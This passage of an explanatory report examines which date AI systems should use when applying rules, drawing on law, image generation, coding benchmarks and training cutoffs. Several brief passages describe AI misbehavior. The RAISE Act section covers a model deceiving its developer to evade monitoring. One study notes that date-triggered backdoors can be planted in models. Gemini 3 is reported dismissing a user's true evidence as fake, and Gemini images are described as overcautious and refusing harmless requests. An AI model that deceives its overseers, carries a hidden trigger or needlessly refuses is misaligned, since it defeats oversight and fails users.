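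GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better. But a recent cutoff doesn't guarantee current advice, and giving a model search tools did not reliably solve the problem. One set of tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 percentage points, while another lowered it by 3.15. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the model found the correct guideline but also retrieved other documents that may have conflicted with it.

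When a question asked for the advice in an older guideline, the models' accuracy was about 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current versions. The researchers also varied the year in a question from 2000 to 2026 and checked whether a model changed its answer when the guideline changed. GPT-5 switched at the correct point in 3.64% of cases. These models were therefore better suited to advising a patient today than to reviewing a doctor's past decision, though they made serious errors in both tasks.

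### An incident before the reporting law begins

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and regulates developers of the AI models that require the most computation. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration had opened by November 2026. Some of the Act's duties depend on present activity. A large developer may not operate such a model in New York without a current disclosure statement, even if it trained the model years earlier. But the threshold for a large developer is revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, so in January 2027 a compliance agent must apply the new law to 2026 revenue.

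The duty to report "critical safety incidents" is harder to apply around the start date. The New York State Legislature defined four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Suppose a model deceives its developer in this way on 30 December 2026, and an engineer discovers the evidence at 10 a.m. on 2 January 2027.

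The statute's reporting section, *Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026), gives the developer 72 hours from "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or from learning enough facts to form a reasonable belief that one has. If the engineer's evidence is sufficient, the 72 hours end at 10 a.m. on 5 January. The period does not run from the incident itself, so an agent that counted from 30 December would wrongly place the deadline on 2 January.

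The developer's safety committee might not make a formal determination until 4 January, which would give a second deadline of 7 January. The Act joins the two starting points with "or" and does not specify which applies when they differ. The earlier deadline is safer. It also makes more sense of the provision, because otherwise a developer could delay its report by delaying the meeting.

The Act does not settle whether the developer has to report a December incident, because it has an effective date but no transitional rule for earlier incidents. The text favors a duty, since it covers "any" critical safety incident and ties the deadline to what the developer determines or learns, which here happens after the Act takes effect. The legislature also wanted authorities to hear promptly about "ongoing and emerging risks", and a deceptive model may still be running in January. On Scalia's approach,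 the regulated activity is reporting, all of which takes place in 2027.

The argument against a duty to report is that the incident ended before the law took effect, and under *Landgraf* courts need clear evidence before attaching new duties to completed transactions. *Landgraf* is a federal decision and does not control how New York courts read a state statute, but a developer could make the same argument there. The case for reporting is stronger because the duty follows from new knowledge, but it is still an interpretation. The state office could settle the question by regulation. Until it does, an agent should recommend a report by 5 January and explain the uncertainty, particularly because a large developer that wrongly fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

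If the engineer had found the same evidence at 10 a.m. on 31 December, the answer would be even less clear. The discovery that starts the 72 hours would have come before the Act takes effect, but the deadline would fall after it, on 3 January. A court could find that there was no duty to report, that the report was due by 3 January, or that the 72 hours began when the Act took effect at midnight on 1 January. A formal determination on 2 January might start a new period.

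### When "now" covers more than one day

An agent can work on a task for hours or days, so the date of use may not be a single day. Suppose the hotel firm applies the cap in force on the date of decision, and its agent starts on 4,000 claims at 10 p.m. on 30 June 2024. At midnight the cap falls from 150 to 120. Two employees who paid 140 for the same night could receive different amounts because one claim was higher in the queue. The firm could also save money by delaying claims until July.

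The firm can prevent both problems by fixing one date for each claim, such as the day the employee filed it. Using the task's start date would treat everyone in the batch alike, but the firm could still choose when to start. Using its finish date would require the agent to recalculate every claim it handled before midnight.

For safety rules, avoiding harm matters more than consistency within a task. If an agent spends three days planning how to load a warehouse and the shelf limit drops on the second day, it should revise the whole plan before anyone moves a box. Checking the rules only at the start would be a mistake here, though it would be reasonable for expense claims. A sensible arrangement is to record the version of the rules used at the start and check again right before any step that could hurt someone or would be hard to undo. If boxes are already on the shelves, the agent must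 also check them against the new limit.

The time between writing and use can be much longer for documents. An AI system might write a safety manual in December 2026 that workers still use in 2029. The use date is then the day a worker follows an instruction, and the system cannot determine in advance which rules will apply that day. It can state when it checked the rules and suggest a review date, but workers may ignore both.

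Another option is to write "do not exceed the limit posted on the shelf" instead of "do not exceed 600 kg". The instruction then stays correct when the limit changes, as long as someone updates the sign. Programmers do something similar when they make a payroll program look up the tax rate for each payment instead of writing this year's rate into the code. The program still has to look up the rate for the right date, because a correction made in 2029 to a 2026 payment may need the 2026 rate.

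## The case for the date a work was made or the date it depicts

Like a payroll payment, a text, image or program belongs to a particular time, but it may also depict a different one.

One position is that people should judge a work by the standards and technical conditions of the date it was made. A 1962 encyclopedia that gives Jupiter 12 moons was right about the moons astronomers knew of then, and its editors couldn't have listed the ones found later. This is the argument for the event date, with the making of the work treated as the event. A related position is that a depiction should be true to the period it shows, regardless of when it was made. A 1955 film about ancient Rome can meet every professional standard of 1955 and still show soldiers in the wrong armor.

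Suppose a publisher asks an AI system in 2026 to draw a 1962 office for a children's history textbook. People smoked in such offices, so a drawing true to 1962 could include smoking. But the publisher doesn't want to make smoking attractive to the children who will read the book, so the system has reason to judge the drawing's suitability by 2026 standards.

The date the drawing depicts is the only reason to include the cigarettes. The drawing was made in 2026, so the standards at the time it was made are today's. If the publisher reprinted a photograph from 1962 instead, it would be unfair to blame the photographer for showing a smoker. But the publisher would still be choosing that photograph for a textbook in 2026.

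### Smoking in a 1962 office

A publisher can often use a picture that teaches children accurately about 1962 and still make the book suitable for them, because suitability depends on how the book affects children now.

According to the California Department of Education's *Social Content Review*, materials used in the state's public schools must comply with social content standards. The department's *Social Content Sheet*, an abridged version of the standards, bars illustrations that glamorize or encourage tobacco use. If a reference to smoking is more than incidental, the material should also point out the hazards. The sheet's example of an incidental reference is a classic short story that mentions "father's pipe".

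These rules don't ban cigarettes from the drawing. The AI system could show a full ashtray and a tired clerk holding a cigarette, above a caption explaining that many people smoked at work in 1962 and that smoking causes cancer. The scene would then fit 1962, while the caption would follow 2026 standards. The sheet also restricts identifiable brands, so the cigarette packet on the desk should have no logo.

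The system could also leave the cigarettes out, since nobody smoked constantly, but a "No smoking" sign on the office wall would probably be false. One picture without cigarettes would be accurate, but a whole chapter of such pictures would give children the wrong idea, so a reviewer has to look at the chapter as well as the single image.

The staff in the picture are a harder problem because few executives in 1962 were women, and under the sheet's line on occupations, material that portrays executives should represent men and women equally. The sheet's general rule on equal portrayal makes an exception where accuracy limits it, but the line on occupations doesn't repeat that exception. If the exception covers occupations too, the system can draw mostly male executives and the text can explain why. If it doesn't, the rules conflict, because a picture of the executives can't be both typical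 of 1962 and equally divided between men and women. The publisher could draw the typing pool instead, or describe the executives in words. An AI system that can't satisfy both rules should tell the publisher, who may not notice a compromise the system doesn't mention.

The sheet sometimes gives the past clear priority. It calls for humane treatment of people and animals but says books should not omit or gloss over historical cruelty such as slavery.

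The standards that apply in 2026 date from different years. The social content standards date from 2013 and include a policy on older people from 1979. The California Department of Education's *History–Social Science Framework for California Public Schools* (2017) sets criteria for checking textbooks against history standards from 1998. Choosing the use date means applying the standards in force in 2026, however old they are.

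### Google's image generator in February 2024

Google applied a present-day norm to scenes from the past, the opposite mistake to a textbook full of glamorous smokers. In early February 2024 it added image generation to its Gemini app, using the Imagen 2 model. Three weeks later it stopped the app from generating people, after users had received pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, among other things. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) cites this case as an example of how hard historical accuracy is for such systems.

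In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users all over the world who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. Raghavan wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that the model had also become too cautious over time and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan added that people who ask for a particular historical context should get an accurate picture of it.

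The norm made sense for the football players because the user hadn't specified a date or place. A request for German soldiers in 1943 specifies both. Similarly, in the textbook case, the system can choose a varied staff for "an office" but has less choice for "an office in 1962".

Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the feature's return to 28 August 2024. Google's *New in Gemini* announced early access in English for paying users, with a newer model, Imagen 3. It listed technical improvements, better evaluation sets, adversarial testing and "clear product principles", and it excluded photorealistic images of identifiable people and any depictions of minors. It described no specific method for historical scenes, so outsiders could not tell from it how the system would weigh variety against a stated period.

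The episode later influenced US government purchasing. The July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) criticized a model for changing the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in images. It told agencies to buy only language models that "prioritize historical accuracy", among other requirements, but did not define the phrase. It left the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to specify when agencies should apply the same principles to other kinds of AI, which would include pure image generators. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which like the order does not bind textbook publishers, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

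### How well image models handle a past date

Even without Google's tuning, image models often get the past wrong. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić used three open models to generate 30,000 images of everyday activities in ten periods. A request for someone listening to music in the 18th century could produce a person in headphones. To count such errors, the researchers used a language model to list likely anachronisms and a vote among three vision models to decide whether each one appeared. The method flagged 25% of Stable Diffusion 3's images of the 1930s and 20% of its images of the 19th century. These rates are rough because the method agreed with human reviewers only 75% of the time.

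The models also imitated the look of pictures from each period. Stable Diffusion XL drew 93% of its 17th-century scenes as engravings, and still did so for 83% when the researchers asked for photorealism. All three models made most of their images of the 1910s and 1930s black and white. This confuses the date depicted with the date of creation. The 1962 office was in color, and an accurate drawing of it doesn't have to look like an old photograph.

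The researchers compared the people in the images with GPT-4o's estimates of who would plausibly have done each activity. The model FLUX.1 showed more men cooking in earlier centuries than those estimates supported. The researchers acknowledge that the estimates are a poor substitute for historical records, but the result suggests that removing a push for variety would not by itself make the pictures accurate.

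*TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026) tested five open models on subjects such as old buildings, maps and art styles. Human reviewers judged whether each image fit the requested time. No model produced fitting images in more than 75% of cases in any category, and the figure for historical maps was as low as 15%. The researchers left out images of people to keep questions about time separate from questions about stereotypes. Both studies covered open models, and the commercial generators available in December 2026 may do better.

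The publisher could ask another model to check the drawing. Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on this kind of task in *AnachroBench*. They inserted modern objects, such as helicopters and golf carts, into 1,600 photographs from 1870 to 1929. They asked each model whether the object was in the picture and, separately, whether the scene fit its stated country and period. A model that spotted the object should have rejected the scene. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 92.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 80.7% and GPT-4o 73.8%, compared with 88.9% for human evaluators. Most of the open models rejected fewer than half of these scenes.

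Some of the failures were easy to fix. On 84 difficult pairs of original and edited photographs, GPT-4o judged both pictures correctly 10.7% of the time. Telling it when the inserted object came into use raised that to 92.9%. The same information made no difference to Llama 3.2 11B. For the 1962 office, a publisher could give a capable checking model a dated list of office equipment, which would catch the sticky notes because they came out around 1980.

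### The name then and the name now

A map on the office wall might show Bombay, which officially became Mumbai in 1995. The map's label should stay as it was in 1962, but "Bombay (now Mumbai)" suits the caption better because the textbook's readers know the city as Mumbai.

Published rules on names choose different dates for different purposes. Wikipedia's guidance on place names prefers the modern English name, but allows an older one in a historical context if most reliable modern sources use it. Its article on the Battle of Stalingrad therefore keeps that name, although the city is now Volgograd. In 2005 Wikipedia's editors settled a long dispute over one city's name by choosing Danzig for the years 1308 to 1945 and Gdańsk for earlier and later years. They made an exception for biographies, where the name can depend on whether the person was clearly German or clearly Polish.

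Library catalogs choose differently because they have to help people find things. In its subject headings, the Library of Congress uses only a place's latest name if the territory has stayed essentially the same. A book about Bombay in 1962 goes under Mumbai, where readers can find it with books about the city today. When an organization is the author, the *Anglo-American Cataloguing Rules* use the name from when the work was created. Works that appear under a new name get a new heading, and older works stay under the old one. For a person who changes names, the same rules normally choose the latest name, unless people are likely to keep knowing the person by an earlier one.

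For a living person's name, unlike a city's, the present matters more than the date depicted, because using an old name can hurt someone now. Under Wikipedia's style manual, editors generally use a transgender person's current name even for work from before their transition, and add the credited name if the person was already well known under it.

An AI system writing captions needs to distinguish quoting a source from indexing it. It should copy "Bombay" exactly when quoting a letter from 1962, but it may also need to include "Mumbai" when indexing the letter.

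### Programs that depend on an old version

For software, respecting the creation date is a practical matter because code written for the wrong version may not run. Programmers rely on libraries, collections of ready-made functions that other people maintain. A library's application programming interface (API) is the set of functions it offers and how programs must call them. Maintainers add, change and remove functions over time, so many projects record the exact version they need and keep it for years. An AI system that repairs such a project has to write code for the recorded version, even if a newer one exists.

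Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, tested how well 13 models do this. They covered 29 versions of three Python libraries for scientific computing and machine learning: PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. A function counted as stable if it was identical in every version they covered, and as evolving if maintainers had added, changed or removed it. The models answered from memory, without tools, on three tasks:

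- **API calling:** fill in a missing function call in code from a real project.
- **API identification:** name a function from its location in the library and a description with the name removed.
- **Signature recall:** list every parameter, or input, that a named function accepts in a given version.

The researchers combined the results into a Software Evolution Understanding Score (SEUS). For each version *v*, they took a model's score on stable functions, *S*, and on evolving ones, *E*, and calculated the harmonic mean:

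*B* = 2*SE* / (*S* + *E*)

This stays low if either score is low, so a model can't make up for weak knowledge of changes by doing well on functions that never change. For each library and task, they then calculated:

average of *B* − 0.5 × (standard deviation of *E* across versions) − 0.5 × *A*

*A* is the rate of anachronistic errors, meaning answers that would be right for a different version. SEUS averages these results over all libraries and tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 on stable functions and 86.4 on evolving ones, which gives a harmonic mean of about 89. Penalties of 2.0 for inconsistency and 1.0 for anachronism lowered it to 86.0.

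| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | SEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 67.9 |

Cipollone and colleagues added information to the calling task in stages. A description of the missing function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. When they then added a line stating the required library version, the models tried to adjust their answers but were right about as often as before. Likewise, knowing the date doesn't help an expense agent apply the current cap if it doesn't know what the cap is.

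The gain from documentation shows that models use documentation they are given. It doesn't show that the right version's documentation prevents version errors, because the description told the model what the function does but not how it had changed between versions. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) reports more direct support from an earlier test, LibEvolutionEval, which found that retrieving version-specific documentation can improve code completion.

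When the models chose a wrong function, they usually picked another that existed in the required version or invented one. They almost never picked one that existed only in another version. Version mix-ups were more common in signature recall, where generally 6% to 14% of the parameters that models listed for changed functions belonged to another version. Scores on evolving functions were worst for the newest releases, and the models' training cutoffs did not explain the decline. Letting three of the models reason before answering raised their scores on PyTorch, but the gap between stable and evolving functions still widened from release to release.

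Unlike these models, a coding agent can install the recorded version, read its documentation and run the code. Cipollone and colleagues reply that an agent looks things up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, and an outdated call that still runs gives no warning. Running the code in the right environment does catch calls that fail. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* describes a test based on this idea, which runs each generated program under both an old and a new library version.

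Documentation can also be late, as the record of the hotel cap was when the clerk entered it in April. PyTorch has included torch.Size in its public API since its earliest releases, but the official documentation did not list it until version 2.4, in July 2024. An agent that relied only on the documentation for an earlier version would conclude that torch.Size did not exist.

The date an old program was written determines which code will work with it, but not whether anyone should keep running it. If the recorded version has a known security flaw, the agent should report the flaw as a current danger and may need to move the whole project to a newer version.

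### Works with several dates, or none

Suppose the publisher uses a real photograph of the office after all. A photographer took it in 1962, an archive restored and colorized it in 1995, a library scanned it in 2012 and a designer cropped it in 2026. The digital file may carry only the date of the scan or the crop.

The right date depends on whose decision is being judged. The photographer's choices belong to 1962. The green of the carpet may be a guess from 1995, in which case it isn't evidence of the carpet's real color. If the designer crops out a smoker at the edge of the frame, that choice falls under the standards of 2026. If the designer has an AI system erase the cigarette, the label "photograph, 1962" becomes misleading, though the image could still be used as an illustration with an honest caption.

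Translations also combine material from different dates. In a 1962 novel translated in 1990, the plot and the characters' attitudes date from 1962 and the wording from 1990. If the translator used a slur where the original had a neutral word, the customs of 1962 don't excuse it. An AI system that comments on the book's language should check the original before it blames the author.

A reissue can change a work's date even if the text stays the same. The encyclopedia that listed 12 moons was correct in 1962. A publisher who reprinted it in 1980 was selling outdated astronomy if the reprint was sold as a current reference work, but not if it was sold as a facsimile. For programs, Cipollone and colleagues avoided mixing parts from different dates by taking each project's code and its list of required versions from the same saved state. An agent that combined a list from 2019 with code from 2024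 could produce a program that had never existed.

Sometimes nobody knows when a work was made. A photograph can't be older than the newest datable object in it, but it can be decades newer, because people keep old desks and typewriters. Models can estimate a period from the image, but not reliably. Park and colleagues showed six models the original photographs from the 84 difficult pairs and asked them to choose among three periods, one of them modern. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 81.0% of the time and GPT-4o 69.0%, compared with about 33% for guessing. All six models identified the country correctly more often than the period.

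A stated date can also be false. If someone passes off the AI system's drawing as a photograph from 1962, checking for anachronisms may find nothing, because every object in it may be right for the period. Evidence that the creation date is false has to come from the file's history or from a mark left by the generator. Google marks its generated images with SynthID, a watermarking tool that can help identify an image as AI-generated but can't establish the age of an image that has no mark.

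An AI system that has only a range of dates can apply the rule at both ends. If a photograph was taken sometime between 1958 and 1966, a textbook can use it to show that people smoked in offices around 1960, and the exact year makes no difference. The year matters much more when a rule has a cutoff, such as copyright expiry or an instruction to use only works from before 1929. In that case the system should give the range and ask for better evidence, because a guessed year would look like a fact to later readers.

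## The case for answering from the model's training cutoff

The fourth position is that a model that can't look anything up should answer as of its training cutoff and state that date. It has no evidence about what happened after its training data ended. Without a date, a rule from that data looks current and can mislead readers, much as a guessed year does.

In the hotel case, the model's data ends in 2023 and the employee stayed in March 2024. An agent taking this position would report that the cap was 100 at the end of 2023, that it can't tell whether the firm has changed it since, and that someone should check the policy for March. An agent that simply pays 100 relies on the same knowledge but treats 2023 as the present, so the employee loses 40 and can't see why.

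The cutoff has no bearing on which rule governs the claim, since it depends only on when a developer stopped collecting text. It limits the model's evidence, much as the recording date does in a bitemporal record. If asked what the cap was in June 2022, the model should give the figure for that date as it was known at the end of 2023, its cutoff. It still has to choose whether to apply the rules from the event date or the use date, and then state the date of its information.

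The training cutoff can matter even for past events, because lawmakers sometimes pass retroactive laws. For example, training data that ended in May 2019 could not have confirmed that France's digital tax would become law that July and cover income from 1 January.

### Anthropic's instruction to Claude

A prompt dated 1 September 2026 in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) takes this position. It gives the end of June 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff and instructs the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would if talking to someone from the current date, which the software fills in.

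The instruction therefore uses two dates. Someone who comes home in December after six months without news is in a similar position. They can use a calendar to count the days to a deadline in January. If asked who runs a government department, they would name the person who ran it in June and add that this may have changed.

Anthropic asks for the same behavior for officeholders, with a suggestion to search the web. If a user describes an event from after June 2026 and the model can't search, it should neither confirm nor deny that the event happened. It should mention the cutoff only when relevant, but warn the user whenever its information may be outdated.

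The supplied date can change the answer even when the training data stays the same. Suppose the training data included an early announcement of the January increase to 150. A model given the date March 2024 can infer that the increase has probably taken effect, but one that assumes it is still the end of 2023 would pay 100, even though the right figure was in its training data.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a newer prompt, dated 9 November, with the same instruction and a cutoff at the end of May 2026. The prompt also includes a notice that Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026, after the cutoff, to comply with US export controls. The model should confirm this if a user asks. Under the general instruction alone, it should neither confirm nor deny the suspension.

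A user may not know which cutoff applies. Anthropic redirects some queries from its Fable models to Opus 5 as a safeguard, and estimates that this happens in less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Someone who selects Fable 5.1 could therefore get an answer based on knowledge that ends a month earlier. A month rarely matters, but the user can only notice the difference if the answer includes its cutoff date.

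These prompts show what Anthropic wants Claude to do, but not how often Claude does it. Simon Willison, who blogs about AI, also points out that Anthropic has not published some parts of Claude's instructions. According to Claude's own description, the unpublished parts include the guidelines for web search, which could affect how the model weighs its memory against what it finds.

### How long an old answer stays useful

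A stated cutoff helps readers only if they can judge how likely the rule is to have changed since. Suppose a rule changes at random times, on average once every *T* years. The chance that it is still the same *t* years after the cutoff is

*e*^(−*t*/*T*)

Anthropic might retire Claude Fable 5.1 as early as 14 months after its training cutoff. By then, a rule that changes every ten years on average has an 89% chance of being unchanged. The chance is 56% for a rule that changes every two years and 10% for one that changes every six months, like the hotel cap.

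Many rules change on a schedule. If a government revises a tax threshold every January, a model with data up to June 2026 can infer in February 2027 that its figure is almost certainly out of date, even though it doesn't have the new one. It should tell the user this, which is more useful than a general warning that information may have changed.

Putting the same warning on every answer would hide these differences, and people would soon stop reading it. Mentioning the cutoff only when it is relevant avoids this, but the model then has to identify which rules are likely to change.

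In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood needed any intervention. The model relied on older American standards with higher thresholds and expressed no doubt about them. The European Union had set its limit at 15 in February 2024, two months after the model's training data ends, according to Meta. The model could have asked where the workers were and warned that lead limits might have tightened.

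A warning is also less useful when the agent acts on its own answer. If the expense agent pays 100 and adds "according to the 2023 policy", the employee is still 40 short. The agent should hold the payment until someone supplies the March policy. Waiting isn't always better, though. If someone is choking and the only help available is a model on an offline phone, the first-aid advice it learned in training is much better than none.

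### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

A model that treats its training cutoff as the present can be hard to correct. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and it responded as though the year were 2024. He wrote in a post that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025", as quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*.

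When Karpathy offered Gemini 3 proof that it was 2025, the model dismissed the evidence as fabricated, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Karpathy then realized that he "forgot to turn on the 'Google Search' tool". With the tool on, Gemini 3 found the date itself. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes the model's reply that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock".

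This was one conversation, which Karpathy told as a funny story, and the model is now more than a year old. But it shows why the mistake can be hard to correct. If a model treats it as certain that the year is 2024, it will treat an article dated 2025 as fake, and ten such articles as an elaborate trick. The search results probably corrected the model because they came from a tool rather than from the person whose evidence it was treating as fake.

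The same mistake would be more serious in an expense system, where an agent that assumes it is still 2023 could treat a genuine receipt from March 2024 as a forgery and report the employee for fraud.

Some suspicion is reasonable because people lie about dates. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that attackers can manipulate the current year to trigger harmful behavior hidden in a model. If the model neither confirms nor denies a user's claim about the date until it can check, it avoids both accepting a false date and rejecting a true one. Whether users should be able to set the date is a separate dispute.

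### The year in a model's verbs

The usual remedy is to give the model a date in its instructions, but the date may not affect everything the model has learned about time. Van Adrichem and colleagues studied this with two tests.

The first test never asks about the present. The researchers gave a model the opening words "In 1960 there" and measured how likely it was to continue with each of five verbs. For 1960, the most likely continuation is "was". They repeated this for every year from 1950 to 2050 and looked for the first year *y* in which

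*p*(was) + *p*(were) < *p*(is) + *p*(are) + *p*(will)

They took that year as the model's tense-based current year because the model stops writing about years as past at that point. They grouped the present and future forms together because English uses both for the future, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

The test covered 13 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The tense-based year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. An earlier method, based on how well a model predicts dated text, was off by 2.71 years.

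In the second test, the researchers asked for the year directly, using ten prompts such as a request for a story about the current year. Before it was trained to follow instructions, the small model OLMo 2 1B gave answers that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning, which is further training on example requests and answers, it answered 2023, the year its training data ended, to all ten prompts. When the researchers shifted every year in the fine-tuning examples by a fixed amount, the year the model gave moved with them.

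The two years therefore come from different stages of training. The model learns which verb goes with which year from a large amount of ordinary text. It learns what to answer when asked for the year mostly from a much smaller set of fine-tuning examples.

To see what a supplied date changes, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B with a system prompt that gave the current year, then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verbs switched tense at the right year only 1.7% of the time. When the prompt gave the year as 1988, the model answered 1988 but kept using the past tense for years up to 2021.

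The researchers also tried supplied dates on other models, without fine-tuning them for the purpose:

| Model | Stated year correct | Tense-based year correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Directly changing the numbers inside OLMo 2 1B could move either the stated year or the year implied by its verb tenses, but not both at once. Edits aimed at the verbs brought the tense-based year within six years of the target in all eight trials, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

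It is easy to read too much into the 1.7% figure, which comes from one small model, and most of the 351 years are far from any date a developer would supply. Whatever year the prompt gave, the tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030. With 2029 in the prompt, the verbs switched at exactly 2029, but with 2041 they switched at 2024. The study is therefore weak evidence about the ordinary case, in which people use a model a year or two after its cutoff. All the models were open and fairly small, and the best result on verbs came from one of the two largest, so today's leading models may do better.

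The researchers also did not test whether the tense-based year affects which rules a model applies. It might affect only grammar, or it might lead a model to write in March 2024 that the January increase in the hotel cap "will" take effect, and then to apply the old cap. Until someone tests this, developers shouldn't assume that a model that states the year correctly will also use it when applying a rule.

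### Why the cutoff is rarely one clean date

Stating the cutoff also requires knowing what it is. To measure it from the outside, Pęzik and colleagues collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model turn them into about 8,400 questions, and kept the 1,713 that nobody could reliably have answered before the news came out. One question was who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

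Each model had to answer or write "I don't know". A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions. The researchers then ordered the scores by date and used a statistical method to find where the average fell sharply.

| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Measured drops | Questions refused after the last drop |
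|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

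All three dates agree for GPT-4o but are almost three years apart for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. That model also refused only about a third of the questions about events after its measured drop, so a user would often have received an answer with no sign that the event was beyond its knowledge.

Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice. It was 1.25 until February 2023, then 0.93 until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model's main training data may have ended in early 2023, with a smaller amount of later text added. If so, the declared cutoff of January 2025 is accurate as an end point but is a poor guide to what the model knows about 2023 and 2024.

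Their results also suggest another explanation. At least 12 models from nine companies had their first drop in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a stage of training in the same month. The questions may have become harder from that point, though Grok 4 shows no drop there. The companies may also have used a common source of web text that covers later events less well.

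A single cutoff date can overstate how much a model knows. A model like Claude Sonnet 4 could miss a rule change from the middle of 2023 even though its stated cutoff is a year and a half later. A more accurate statement would give two dates, such as "good coverage to early 2023, partial coverage to the end of 2024". These tests used news questions, however, so a model's coverage of tax rules or building codes could end at different points.

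A model's developer can also give it the wrong date. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024 and would not reliably state later facts. The model attributed the date to a system prompt that, according to dmarkin, is present even when API users write their own instructions. Another user reproduced the problem and noted that the documentation gives a cutoff of 31 August 2025, 14 months later. A third got news from as late as June 2025 without a web search.

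These are users' reports, and they rely partly on what the model wrote about its own instructions. If they are right, the model stated a cutoff, but the wrong one. Placing the cutoff too early is safer than placing it too late, because it prompts users to check for changes. But if a safety limit fell in March 2025, the model might have been trained on the new limit and still given the user the old one, with a note that its information ended in June 2024.

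### Answering as of an earlier date

A firm that wants the same answer from several models with different cutoffs could tell them all, including those with newer data, to answer as of the end of 2023. Someone judging a past decision also needs an answer limited to what people knew at the time. In both cases, the model has to ignore some of what it has learned.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, tested whether models can do this. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro a date in the past and four kinds of task:

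- **Share prices:** predict the price of one of seven large technology companies a year after the given date. An answer within 3% of the real price counted as a leak of later knowledge.
- **Events:** give the exact date of an unexpected event, such as a disaster, that was still a week, a month or a year away. Any correct answer was a leak.
- **Facts:** list facts about a Wikipedia topic. A leak was a fact that appears in the latest version of the page but not in the version from the given date.
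- **Papers:** list notable computer science papers. A leak was a paper that first appeared on or after the given date.

For share prices and events, the researchers first asked each question without a date restriction. They counted only the cases in which the model answered correctly, because it couldn't leak information it hadn't learned.

They then compared several kinds of prompt. The table shows how often the models leaked later information when the prompt gave only the date, and when it also told them to avoid using it.

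| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 86.6% → 7.2% | 86.6% → 43.9% | 36.2% → 5.9% |
| Events a week away | 67.3% → 38.0% | 60.3% → 26.7% | 97.4% → 97.7% |
| Events a year away | 12.1% → 3.5% | 27.9% → 1.9% | 86.1% → 71.7% |
| Facts | 12.5% → 10.2% | 19.8% → 20.8% | 13.8% → 14.0% |
| Papers | 82.0% → 86.1% | 66.2% → 80.5% | 78.4% → 77.3% |

The explicit instruction helped a lot with share prices, hardly helped with facts, and made two of the three models worse with papers. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may learn a paper's date less firmly because it is a minor detail compared with the paper's content. The same could be true of a rule's effective date, since people discuss what a rule requires far more often than when it took effect.

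GPT-4o's improvement on share prices is also less impressive than it looks, because the model avoided the real prices partly by giving very poor predictions rather than by reasoning well from what people knew at the time. With the explicit instruction, its average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from about 72 to 491.

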